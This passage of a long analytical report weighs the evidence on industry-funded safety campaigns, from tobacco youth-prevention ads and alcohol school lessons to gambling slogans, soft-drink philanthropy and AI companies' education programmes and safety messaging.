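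That analysis compared individual pupils by how often they recalled seeing each campaign. High recall meant "often" or "very often" in both later rounds, and low recall meant "rarely" or "never". The table gives odds ratios for high versus low recall, with 95% confidence intervals. A favorable result is below 1 in the first four rows and above 1 in the last three.

| Outcome in the final round | "truth" | "Think. Don't Smoke" |
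|---|---|---|
| Intends to smoke soon | 0.48 (0.32–0.70) | 1.76 (1.10–2.83) |
| Open to smoking | 0.78 (0.62–0.99) | 1.19 (0.90–1.59) |
| Has started smoking (at least once in the past 30 days) | 0.75 (0.63–0.88) | 1.19 (0.88–1.63) |
| Has started smoking on 20 or more of the past 30 days | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.07 (0.71–1.62) |
| Low-risk pupils: disapproves of smoking by people their age | 1.58 (1.32–1.89) | 1.41 (1.09–1.81) |
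| Low-risk pupils: sees not smoking as a way to express independence | 1.43 (1.22–1.69) | 1.40 (1.10–1.77) |
| Low-risk pupils: believes that one in three who start by 18 will die of it | 2.03 (1.68–2.44) | 1.41 (1.00–1.98) |

Pupils who often saw "truth" were less likely to start smoking. About 17% of the pupils who did not smoke at the beginning had started by the end. An odds ratio of 0.75 would lower that share to about 13%.

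Pupils who often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" were not clearly more or less likely to start smoking. Fewer than 7% of pupils had high recall of the campaign, so the estimates are imprecise. An odds ratio anywhere from 0.88 to 1.63 fits the data, so the campaign could have had a small benefit or done considerable harm.

Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign was associated with some helpful beliefs among low-risk pupils, who had never tried smoking and firmly ruled it out. It did about as well as the "truth" campaign on the belief that not smoking is a form of independence. Among high-risk pupils, who had tried smoking or were open to it, high recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" was not associated with a change in any of the seven beliefs surveyed. Davis and colleagues think this fits a campaign designed around teenagers who were already committed to not smoking. They add that it gives some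 support to the suspicion that the companies chose messages that would have little effect on likely smokers. But the result would look the same if the advertisers had misjudged their audience.

The changes in belief are also smaller than they sound. Davis and colleagues describe an odds ratio of 1.41 as "41%" more likely, a common shortcut that is accurate only for rare outcomes. About 59% of low-risk pupils disapproved of smoking by people their age, and an odds ratio of 1.41 would raise that to about 67%, an increase of roughly an eighth. The same correction also reduces the changes in belief associated with "truth".

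The most worrying result for Philip Morris concerns the intention to smoke soon. Only about 4% of the pupils in that analysis developed this intention, and an odds ratio of 1.76 would raise the share to about 7%. The link also appeared at medium recall, where it was too clear to dismiss as chance. But high recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" had no significant relation to the other four measures of intention. One of these was whether pupils expected to smoke within a year, and it is hard to see why a campaign would make teenagers intend to smoke soon without also raising that expectation.

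The order of events is also uncertain. Davis and colleagues measured recall partly in the final round, at the same time as intentions to smoke, so an interest in smoking may have come first and made the industry's advertisements more memorable. That explanation is incomplete, because the same interest should also have made "truth" more memorable, yet recall of "truth" was associated with weaker intentions to smoke.

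The American Legacy Foundation had a stake in these comparisons because it was evaluating its own campaign against a competitor's, though it did not profit from smoking. Healton and another staff member co-wrote the foundation's 2002 report, and a foundation employee co-wrote the 2009 study. Davis and colleagues conclude by noting that funding for "truth" had fallen by more than half since 2001 and arguing that such campaigns should remain a priority. These ties make studies by people outside the foundation more valuable, but they don't make the numbers wrong.

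### A randomised experiment

In *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance* (2006), Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues at Stanford University reported the kind of experiment that Philip Morris never ran before broadcasting. They declared no competing interests. They randomly assigned 832 pupils aged 14 to 17 at a large public high school in California to watch different sets of five advertisements. Some watched anti-smoking advertisements by Philip Morris or Lorillard, others watched the American Legacy Foundation's, and a comparison group watched advertisements against drunk driving. The groups should have been about equal in curiosity about smoking, family habits and everything else because they were assigned at random, so a difference afterwards was probably due to what they watched.

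Pupils rated the tobacco companies' advertisements less favourably than the foundation's, and their intention to smoke did not depend on which set they had seen. But the pupils who had watched the companies' advertisements had more favourable attitudes towards tobacco companies afterwards. This is the best evidence that the advertisements improved the industry's image, because it does not depend on anyone's memory or on who was watching television.

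The result on intentions is harder to interpret, because the foundation's advertisements did not change intentions either, even though other studies link "truth" to less smoking. Perhaps five advertisements in one sitting are too few to change a teenager's intentions. If so, the experiment could have missed either a benefit or a harm from the industry's advertisements. Henriksen and colleagues measured the effects immediately, at one school, and did not follow the pupils to see who smoked.

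They nonetheless concluded that such advertising is "likely to be more harmful than helpful to youth", because it makes the public more sympathetic to the companies. Their experiment demonstrated the gain in sympathy but not the later harm. The harm is plausible, since teenagers who like the companies may pay less attention to campaigns that attack the industry, such as "truth".

### Industry advertisements that did better

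The record is not uniformly bad. Donovan, Jalleh and Carter (2006), in *Tobacco Industry Smoking Prevention Advertisements' Impact on Youth Motivation for Smoking*, tested three advertisements adapted from a campaign that British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International had run on MTV Europe. Each showed a stylish teenager and ended with the words "doesn't smoke". One showed Matt, a 15-year-old surfer, practising, falling and then succeeding. None mentioned health risks.

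Interviewers stopped 257 people aged 14 to 18 in a shopping mall and showed each one an industry advertisement. The researchers compared their reactions with earlier tests of public anti-smoking advertisements from Western Australia. Among smokers aged 14 and 15, 11% said the industry's advertisements made them want "a lot" not to smoke in future. Among the public advertisements, the figure was 13% for a set that paired smoking with maggots and cockroaches, 10% for a set about bad breath, poor fitness and cost, and 3% for a set that mocked smoking in fashion and soap operas.

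The industry's advertisements did less well with older teenagers. Only 18% of non-smokers aged 16 to 18 said they felt this way "a lot", compared with 42% for the maggots and cockroaches. Yet about nine in ten of the older non-smokers found the industry's message at least somewhat believable.

Donovan and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no advertisements, and they had tested the other advertisements at different times. A teenager's immediate answer to an interviewer is also weak evidence of what they will decide about smoking two years later. Still, neither the researchers nor their funder, Australia's National Heart Foundation, had any reason to flatter the industry. Donovan and colleagues also cite an American comparison of eight industry advertisements with 37 from health organisations, which found little difference in how young people responded.

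Donovan and colleagues point out that if critics complain that the industry's advertisements don't work, a company can respond by making a better one. The company's image would still benefit, and they suggest that this may be the more important reason to call for the advertisements' withdrawal. They note that Farrelly's surveys had also found more favourable attitudes towards tobacco companies among teenagers who had seen the industry's advertisements.

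A newer study from China found the same mixture of poor rankings and fairly good reactions. In *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed eight anti-smoking advertisements to 125 pupils aged 10 to 18 in Beijing and Kunming. One was Philip Morris's "Think, don't smoke", which had a party scene and some jokes. 27.2% of pupils named it the least effective of the eight, and only an advertisement with a celebrity was named more often. It also had the lowest credibility score.

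Yet 82.4% of the pupils agreed that the Philip Morris advertisement made them less likely to try smoking. Most of the other advertisements scored higher, up to 92.8% for one on how smoking damages the organs. An advertisement on premature ageing from The Real Cost, a campaign by the US Food and Drug Administration, scored lower.

Only two of the 125 pupils smoked, and all the pupils knew they were judging anti-smoking messages, so it was easy for them to agree. The study is therefore poor evidence of whether the advertisement prevents smoking or backfires, although Chen and colleagues call industry campaigns in general "proven counterproductive".

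### Reactance and forbidden fruit

Researchers who believe that the advertisements backfired usually give one of two explanations. One is psychological reactance, a theory proposed by the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1966. When people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they want to restore it, and they may want the forbidden thing more or go ahead and do it. "Think. Don't Smoke" is an order, and teenagers often resent orders. The designers of "truth" tried to use the same impulse by giving teenagers the tobacco companies to rebel against.

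The "forbidden fruit" account depends on what a cigarette represents. If an advertisement presents smoking as a choice for adults, a cigarette becomes a sign of being grown up, which is what many 14-year-olds want to be. This could happen even if nobody felt they were being told what to do.

In the California experiment, teenagers who watched the companies' advertisements did not report a stronger intention to smoke, although both accounts imply that the advertisements should make smoking more attractive to them. The teenagers rated the advertisements poorly, which could be mild reactance. But they also had a more favorable view of tobacco companies afterward, which reactance would not normally produce, because people who resent being told what to do tend not to like whoever is telling them.

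The ratings study does not fit reactance well either. Advertisements that told teenagers directly not to smoke should have provoked the most resistance, yet they had little relation to smoking. The association was with advertisements addressed to parents. Perhaps teenagers dislike overhearing advice on how to manage them, or the advertisements prompted clumsy lectures at home. Wakefield and colleagues had no data to test either idea.

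The experiment does not rule out these accounts. The idea that smoking is for adults might take months of repetition to sink in, which five advertisements in a classroom cannot reproduce. Reactance may also matter mainly for teenagers who are already inclined to smoke. In the telephone surveys, these teenagers responded coolly to "Think. Don't Smoke", which is consistent with reactance, although people can dislike an anti-smoking advertisement without becoming more likely to smoke.

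### How long the effects of "truth" last

Critics of the tobacco companies often use "truth" as proof that a campaign can work if its sponsor wants it to. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the campaign prevented 450,000 young people from starting to smoke. Later work raises the possibility that some of them only delayed starting.

Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns*, followed young people from their last year of high school until they were 19 or 20. They used television ratings to estimate how much advertising from "truth" and state campaigns was available where each person lived at 18. Among 7,502 people who had never smoked at 18, those from areas with more advertising were no less likely to have started one or two years later. Among 11,998 who did not smoke daily at 18, those from areas with more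 advertising were no less likely to have begun smoking daily.

These results do not contradict the finding that "truth" reduced smoking among younger pupils. Colston and colleagues suspect that the campaigns worked in the short term but that the effect faded. Many of the people they followed were leaving home, a time when young adults take up risky habits. Television ratings also missed online advertising, where teenagers were spending more of their time, and the measure combined "truth" with state campaigns that may have been more or less effective.

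This fading lowers the standard for judging the industry's campaigns. "Truth" is still supported by better evidence than any tobacco company's campaign, including a link to fewer teenagers starting to smoke. But its lasting effect on smoking is uncertain, so the difference between a good campaign and a useless one may be smaller than supporters of "Truth" suggest.

### Did the advertisements cause smoking?

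Studies using recall, ratings and random assignment found no reduction in smoking or in the intention to smoke that researchers could credit to "Think. Don't Smoke" or similar industry campaigns. A national survey and an experiment did find an improvement in the companies' image. The lack of a demonstrated benefit does not prove that the ads never put a teenager off smoking, but after hundreds of millions of dollars of advertising, it was reasonable to expect the companies to have evidence that the campaigns worked.

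The claim that the advertisements caused smoking is based on associations, and people have tended to state it more strongly when repeating it. Wakefield and colleagues wrote that the parent-targeted advertisements "may have harmful relations" with older teenagers' smoking. HealthDay quoted those words in *Youth Anti-Smoking Ads Can Have Opposite Effect* but also wrote that the advertisements "actually increased the likelihood of smoking". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids likewise wrote in *Big Surprise* (2023) that they "increased the likelihood that kids would smoke". The National Cancer Institute worded its conclusion better, writing that industry campaigns "have not worked and may even increase youth smoking".

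Similar associations appear for anti-smoking messages unconnected to the industry. Reason's *Anti-Smoking Ads Backfire?* describes a study by Paek and Gunther in which students who had seen more anti-smoking messages of any kind were generally more inclined to smoke. The exception was students who thought the messages had influenced their friends. Paek and Gunther believed the messages stimulated rebellion and curiosity, but students already curious about smoking may also notice more messages.

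Colston and colleagues found a similar result for "truth" and the state campaigns. When they reran their analysis on only the people with complete data, those from the areas with the most advertising had a 43% higher risk of starting to smoke than those from the areas with the least (confidence interval 1% to 103%). They reported this as an exception in a check on their main results and did not conclude that "truth" makes people smoke. The association between Philip Morris's advertisements for parents and teenage smoking comes from a larger study and is less likely to be due to chance. But it is also a correlation between television ratings and smoking, and no experiment has confirmed it.

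## Do other industries' prevention campaigns show the same pattern?

Alcohol, gambling and soft-drink companies have paid for safety campaigns that closely resemble the tobacco industry's in content. Researchers know much less about the campaigns' effects. The best evidence comes from experiments that tested two British gambling slogans and found no sign that either made people bet less.

### How a true message can protect its sponsor

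A company's campaign can be entirely truthful and still benefit the company in ways unrelated to safety, for example by making customers responsible for avoiding harm. Dorfman and colleagues describe how Coca-Cola put calorie counts on the front of its bottles and cans, "making it easier for you to make informed choices". The labels may well have helped some customers choose better, but they also supported the company's position that health is ultimately up to the customer.

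A company can also gain trust by working through a school or charity. Diageo, the maker of Guinness and Smirnoff, has sponsored the Smashed Project since 2005. Actors perform a play about under-age drinking, and teachers follow it with prepared lessons. Diageo planned to bring it to 90 British schools in 2018. *Distilling the curriculum* (van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues, 2022) found that the project's website did not disclose who funded it. Parents who hear about the play from a school will probably trust it more than a leaflet from a distiller.

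Safety messages often leave out how a company designs and sells its product. British gambling companies must publish warnings about the odds on their games, which inform customers about the product rather than their own self-control. Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) found in *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels* that operators overwhelmingly made these warnings hard to use, for instance by using small type or a confusing format, or by putting them on an obscure help screen. Meanwhile, the industry's own slogan, "When the fun stops, stop", appeared in shop windows, in television advertisements and on footballers' sleeves.

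A campaign can give lawmakers an alternative to regulation. The slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop" came from the Senet Group, which four of Britain's largest bookmakers set up in 2014 in response to public concern about gambling. When the government reviewed its rules on gaming machines in 2016, the group wrote in a letter that voluntary commitments could deliver results "better, faster and at less cost to the taxpayer and consumer". *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (Van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) quotes the letter in its history of the campaign.

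Finally, a warning may help a company in court. If a gambler sued a bookmaker over his losses, the bookmaker could reply that its advertisements had told him when to stop. This is the least documented of the five benefits. The history of the Senet Group mentions that measures that rely on individual willpower "minimise legal liability to producers", but it gives no example of a slogan doing so.

An analysis of a campaign's content can show that it offers the sponsor these benefits, but not whether it also reduces harm.

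### Alcohol lessons in schools

Before van Schalkwyk and colleagues studied school programmes, nobody had systematically examined the lessons that alcohol companies help to pay for. They chose three British programmes: Smashed, Talk About Alcohol and Drinkaware for Education. Talk About Alcohol comes from a charity that received between 21% and 40% of its income from companies in the three years to 2020, and Drinkaware for Education comes from a charity that the alcohol industry funds.

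The researchers collected the teaching materials from websites and teachers between 2017 and 2019. These included a 116-page manual for Talk About Alcohol, 19 pages of Smashed lessons, and Drinkaware lessons on five topics with slides, worksheets and films. The researchers picked programmes that reached many pupils and that the industry promoted. They picked Smashed and Drinkaware partly because of earlier complaints of bias, so the sample may lean towards the more questionable programmes.

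Two researchers independently read all the materials, and each listed themes. Drawing on earlier research on industry-funded lessons, they began by looking at how the materials defined the problem, whom they held responsible, and which harms and influences they included. The researchers added themes as they read, agreed on a joint list through discussion, and used it to reread all the materials. They also noted what the materials left out.

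All three programmes explained under-age drinking mainly by peer pressure and young people's poor choices. In one Smashed lesson, pupils rank the things that influence people, and the suggestions include the weather, the news, an argument, friends and Facebook, but not advertising. The researchers found only one reference to alcohol advertising in any of the materials, in an optional exercise for pupils to do at home with their parents, and nothing on how price or availability affects drinking.

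The programmes also presented moderate drinking as a normal adult pleasure. The phrase "responsible drinking" appears 28 times in the Talk About Alcohol manual, and one of its classroom games has children name five brands of alcohol. The British Smashed lessons left out cancer, and the New Zealand version mentioned only cancers of the mouth and throat. The Talk About Alcohol manual included breast cancer but linked it to excessive drinking, although the risk rises steadily with the amount a person drinks.

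Unlike most of the tobacco companies' programmes, the alcohol programmes described harms. They also taught pupils how to drink in moderation later, when they were older, so a pupil who learned the lesson could still become a customer.

The study cannot show that industry money shaped the lessons, because the researchers did not compare them with lessons from other funders, and health agencies also write about peer pressure. The researchers did find that an earlier edition of the Talk About Alcohol manual briefly discussed marketing, including sweet "alcopops", while the edition they studied did not. The omission may reflect industry influence, but nobody outside the charity knows why the passage was removed.

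The content also doesn't show whether the lessons work. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues point to a systematic review that rated Life Skills Training, the course that two cigarette makers once promoted, as potentially effective against young people's drinking. A lesson can therefore suit its sponsor and still do some good, as the researchers acknowledge. They recommend that schools stop using industry-supported materials because of the conflict of interest and the lack of robust, independent evidence of benefit, not because of evidence that pupils drink more afterwards.

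The history of the Senet Group cites some evidence on the effects of advertisements about alcohol, from an Australian study that compared those by public health agencies with those by industry-funded bodies. The industry-funded advertisements were less effective at making people want to drink less, and they left viewers with a more favourable impression of drinkers. Like much of the research on tobacco, the study measured intentions and attitudes, not how much people went on to drink.

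### "When the fun stops, stop"

The Senet Group launched its slogan in 2015 in black letters on a yellow strip, with "FUN" the largest word. A few months later it adjusted the lettering to put "FUN" and "STOP" in "better balance", but "FUN" remained larger. By 2018 about 40% of British gambling companies displayed the slogan.

The group said the campaign had "helped over a third of regular gamblers control their gambling". The claim came from online surveys that a market research company ran for the group between 2015 and 2017, each with about 2,000 adults. People reported whether they recognised the slogan and whether it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly, but nobody checked what they bet. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, rejected a claim by the group that the campaign reduced harm. According to van Schalkwyk and colleagues, the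 group kept making such claims elsewhere.

In *Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested the slogan in three randomised experiments. They recruited British adults online who had gambled before, gave them money, and let them keep whatever they did not bet. Some saw the slogan while gambling and others did not. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and a university and public and charitable research bodies funded the work. In the table, the figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

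| Game | Participants | Betting with the slogan, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Football bets | 254 with the slogan, 252 without | Accepted 41.3% of available bets, against 37.8% (odds ratio 1.22; 0.93 to 1.61) |
| Online roulette | 501 with a yellow slogan, 500 with a black-and-white one, 499 without | Yellow: bet 3.64% more of the available money (0.00% to 7.27%). Black and white: no credible difference |
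| Football bets | 502 with the slogan, 501 without | No credible difference; the largest was a 5.87% higher probability of betting everything (−1.44% to 13.20%) |

People who saw the slogan did not clearly bet less in any of the experiments. In conference slides from 2020, Newall pointed out that the strongest effect in each experiment was a trend towards more betting and called this a "backfire" effect. The evidence for a backfire is weak. Only the yellow slogan in the roulette game produced a credible difference, and its interval starts at zero. Even if the slogan did nothing, the strongest effects in three experiments would all point towards more betting one time in eight.

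The experiments also lasted only a single sitting, and participants bet small sums that the researchers had supplied. The slogan might still help someone on a long losing streak with their own money. But the Senet Group had claimed that millions of people had changed their behaviour, and an effect that widespread should have shown up at least slightly among 3,000 gamblers.

In October 2021 the industry replaced the slogan with "Take time to think". Its trade body argued in a PoliticsHome article that most customers ignore hard-hitting messages because they don't think such messages apply to them. Even if that is true, a mild message may not work better. In *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested the new slogan on 2,278 online gamblers. Each earned £5 for a short typing task and could bet it on roulette. One group saw no slogan,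 another had it on screen throughout, and another also had to close a pop-up with the slogan before playing.

Neither version had a credible effect on how much people bet, how fast they played, how many times they spun the wheel or whether they asked for information about help. The pop-up result makes it harder to argue that players simply overlooked the message. But the researchers calculated that 500 people per group would give them only a 79% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points in the share of money bet. Their groups had at least 727 people, but they could still have missed a difference of one or two points. Across millions of gamblers, a reduction that small might justify a cheap slogan, but no one has shown that the slogan produces one.

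The industry still publicises how many people its messages reach. *Safer Gambling Week Hits 472 Million Impressions* (2026) reports the trade body's figure for social media views during its November campaign, almost six times the previous year's. *Safer Gambling Week Returns For Its Tenth Year* (2026) reports a more useful number, the 281,000 deposit limits that customers set during the 2025 campaign. This at least counts something people did, which was to cap what they could pay into their accounts. To credit the campaign, one would need to know how many limits customers set in an ordinary week.

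Spending on safety messages has also been small. A University of Bristol report put the industry's paid advertising at more than £1.5 billion a year. GambleAware's Bet Regret campaign cost £3.3 million in 2019, about 0.22% of that. GambleAware was a charity funded by the industry, but it still criticised the companies. In 2024 it called for "more compelling health warnings" to replace the slogan "Take time to think" and complained that operators were misusing its logo (SBC News, 2024).

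The slogans have not held off regulation indefinitely, if that was their purpose. The British government is working on independently developed messages to replace "industry ownership of safer gambling messaging", according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling*. In *Gambling Harm* (2026), the House of Lords Liaison Committee judges the partly self-regulatory system insufficient and recommends a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues did not try to establish the companies' motives or whether the campaign delayed these steps.

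### Soft drinks and the open pursuit of sales

In 2010, for the first time in 23 years, PepsiCo did not advertise during the Super Bowl. It focused instead on the Refresh Project, which gave more than $20 million to community projects that won public votes online. This was reputation management with no safety content. Coca-Cola's Live Positively campaign had both, combining calorie labels and exercise advice with gifts such as $2 million to refurbish basketball courts and school sports fields. Dorfman and colleagues argue that the emphasis on exercise drew attention away from what people drank, much as the cigarette makers' emphasis on parents and friends drew attention away from advertising.

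Unlike the tobacco companies, the soft-drink companies were open about wanting to sell more. A PepsiCo marketing officer said that the Refresh Project came out of "brand marketing dollars" and could "help the bottom line". From January 2011, people who bought specially marked drinks received up to 100 extra votes. PepsiCo reported that people aged roughly 11 to 31 who knew about the project were more inclined to buy its products. A cigarette company could not have publicized such a result among teenagers, especially after the 1998 settlement.

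A wish to prevent regulation is harder to document. Both companies belonged to Americans Against Food Taxes, a group of mainly food and drink companies. The group ran a $10 million television campaign against soft drink taxes. Their membership is good evidence that they opposed the taxes but only indirect evidence about why they paid for parks and labels.

Soft-drink companies also moved sooner than tobacco companies did. Philip Morris's PM21 advertisements came decades after the public had learned that smoking causes cancer. They improved the company's image among the few people who had no opinion of it, but hardened the views of the many who already disliked it. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo started while most people still liked them, and Dorfman and colleagues expect this to make their campaigns better at winning goodwill.

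PepsiCo measured media impressions and intention to buy, neither of which shows whether anyone's health improved. If the project increased sales of sugary drinks, it may have made obesity slightly worse.

### Industry involvement that did change behaviour

Some work with gambling companies has produced measurable changes. Newall and colleagues cite field studies, run with operators, in which messages encouraged customers to set deposit limits. Unlike the slogans, these messages promoted one specific action that customers could take immediately on their own accounts, and a limit still applies after the customer forgets the message. The operators' role was also different, since researchers could observe what customers did. Still, a customer can set a limit too high to matter or move to another bookmaker, so more limits do not necessarily mean less harm.

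Another promising example is the activity statement, which summarises a customer's gambling in the way a bank statement summarises spending. The Behavioural Insights Team (2026), a British research organisation, developed such statements with people who had experienced gambling harm. It reports that the statements reduced gambling in a trial with more than 5,000 participants, but the setting was simulated, so the effect on how customers gamble with their own money is unknown. A related trial of safer gambling messages by the Behavioural Insights Team (2025) was apparently funded from regulatory settlements, payments that operators make after breaking the regulator's rules. If so, the industry supplied that money as a penalty rather than as publicity.

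A laboratory experiment suggests that personal information may work better than a slogan. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) had 45 casual gamblers play a roulette game rigged so that they lost. Players bet less after messages about their own spending than after generic warnings, which worked no better than neutral messages. But they were betting play money, and 45 people are too few for firm conclusions.

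How much business a company would lose if people followed its advice also matters. The alcohol lessons include advice to choose a driver who will not drink. Friends who follow it are less likely to crash, and the company loses only one person's custom for the evening. By contrast, the gambling industry relies heavily on a small proportion of high-spending customers, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee. A message that persuaded those customers to stop would cost the companies some of their most valuable business.

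## What safety messages do AI companies pay for, and how far does the tobacco comparison hold?

AI companies publicise their products' safeguards, fund lessons and research, support bills, warn of disaster and publish rules for their own conduct. The tobacco record is a good reason to ask for measured results before believing that any of this reduces risk, but it doesn't justify assuming that the messages are a sham. This is because AI is useful, its makers can make it safer, and outsiders have no archive of internal documents like the one that exposed the cigarette makers' aims.

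### Six kinds of message

The most visible messages describe product safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders, reminders to take a break, and controls for parents. The nearest tobacco equivalent is the "low tar" cigarette. Tobacco companies presented it as an improvement, and Judge Kessler later made them publish corrections about it.

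AI companies also pay for education. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with CodeAI, a non-profit that supplies computing lessons to schools. Since July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have funded an academy that trains teachers. These programmes most resemble tobacco's prevention campaigns, because they also reach young people through schools.

Some companies fund research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helped pay for a trial of the company's Gemini chatbot in schools in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) presents the results partly as an answer to the worry that pupils use AI to avoid thinking.

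Companies also form political coalitions. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft endorsed a US Senate bill to fund the development of AI literacy lessons, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Back Bill to Fund 'AI Literacy' in Schools*.

Other messages warn of catastrophe, such as mass unemployment, engineered diseases or AI that escapes human control. In April 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated a warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*.

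Companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The company documents that De, Lima and Zou had collected by July 2025 for *What is Safety?* (2026) include Anthropic's framework, which has a scale of "AI Safety Levels".

Outsiders can check some of these messages more easily than others. They can try out a safeguard, test pupils after a lesson, or compare a framework with what the company later does, but a warning about the future may take years to prove right or wrong.

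### Lessons and teacher training

The table lists three education programmes. *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025) reports the academy's funding. Google (2024) announced the grant for Experience AI, a set of lessons that Google DeepMind created with the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity.

| Programme | Sponsor and sum | Content | Published measures |
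|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy for AI Instruction | Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic; $23 million over five years | Free workshops and online courses for teachers | Target of 400,000 teachers by 2030 |
| OpenAI's partnership with CodeAI | OpenAI; no sum announced | Introductory lessons, a competition, career talks and advice on a year-long course | Numbers of pupils |
| Experience AI | Google DeepMind and Google.org; $10 million from Google.org in 2024 | Lessons for ages 11 to 14 and teacher training | Downloads, numbers trained, and surveys of teachers and pupils |

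The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, set up the academy with the three companies. OpenAI promised $10 million of the $23 million total, with $8 million in funding and $2 million in engineering help, computing and advice. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) also offers course developers priority access to the company's technology. The total comes to about $58 for each of the 400,000 teachers, which would pay for a short course but not much support afterwards.

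Some of the training companies offer teachers is close to a product demonstration. In summer 2025, the day before the union announced the academy, Microsoft showed about 200 teachers in Manhattan how to use its Copilot chatbot for emails and lesson plans. The session reminded Natasha Singer of the *New York Times*, who was there, of the seminars drug companies used to hold for doctors, according to The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*.

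At the academy, teachers train other teachers, with limited support from the developers. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes a March 2026 session where about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The session was very different from a sales pitch, but it still taught teachers to use AI for more of their work. A columnist in Government Technology doubted that the sponsors would give honest advice on when not to use AI in class.

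The companies' money has not stopped the union from opposing some uses of AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, called in 2026 for elementary schools to hold off on using AI with pupils. The head of its New York City affiliate supports the city's one-year ban on pupils' use of AI tools in most schools.

The union also won concessions from its sponsors. Microsoft signed a binding agreement with the academy in September 2026, while OpenAI was still negotiating. AFT (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had signed one too. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) forbids companies to train AI models on data from pupils or teachers, with a narrow exception for safety. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) lists other terms, including a ban on companion chatbots and a duty to report data breaches within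 72 hours.

The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and it excludes general-purpose products, such as office software, even when schools use them. The academy can expel a company that fails to correct a serious breach, but it would be punishing one of its own funders. School districts can avoid that problem by writing the same terms into their own contracts.

CodeAI, which called itself Code.org until 2026, used money from Microsoft and Google to help persuade dozens of states to pass laws promoting computer science. GeekWire reports that 33 million students have taken part in its Hour of AI and more than 75,000 have taken AI Foundations, its high-school course. These figures measure how many students took part, and neither OpenAI nor CodeAI announced a plan to find out what students learn from their partnership.

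OpenAI and CodeAI published nearly the same text about their partnership on the same day. Both versions describe a joint advisory council of experts on child development and learning. OpenAI's *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (2026) adds that the council will help shape ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched that day. CodeAI's *Partnering with OpenAI to Prepare the First AI Generation* (2026) does not mention the product, so a teacher who read only that version would not learn that the lessons coincided with a launch aimed at the same pupils.

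Experience AI has published the most evidence. By February 2026, people had downloaded its materials more than 700,000 times, and its partners had trained more than 30,000 educators. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI Global impact report* (2026) estimates that these educators "can reach" 2.9 million young people, though its executive summary describes them as already "reaching" that many. In a survey of 23,985 pupils, 87% agreed that they knew more about the benefits and risks of AI. The report describes no test of their knowledge and no comparison with pupils who had not taken the lessons.

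The lessons are more than advertising. The foundation avoids words and pictures that give AI human traits, so that pupils see it as a technology that people build and control. But the lessons also present Google DeepMind's staff as role models, and one British head of computing found it "really reassuring" that the company had helped produce the materials. Google may gain trust from the programme whether or not pupils become more careful.

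Researchers can measure behaviour as well as opinions. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these faulty prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils.

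Classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, and the analysis excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the groups may have differed for reasons other than the workshop. The study still gives reason to doubt surveys like Experience AI's, because pupils' reports about themselves did not reliably predict how they behaved.

Teaching people to use AI better need not make them use it less. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students' AI literacy predicted how they relied on AI but not how much. An AI company can therefore teach pupils to question a chatbot's answers and still keep them as users. Its commercial interest conflicts more sharply with teaching them when to avoid AI altogether, a skill that Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out of their study.

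### How companies define "safety"

De and colleagues studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety in general. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results from each site. The 75 documents were 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

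The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts give people authority or responsibility and what they leave out. Two of them read samples and agreed on a list of labels, such as "developer responsibility" and "cautious innovation". One then applied the labels to all the documents, and the team looked for patterns.

They found that the companies spread responsibility widely but were vague about who is accountable for harm after it happens. Google, for example, wrote that users should not trust an AI system more than it deserves and called for guidance from governments and civil society. It also urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

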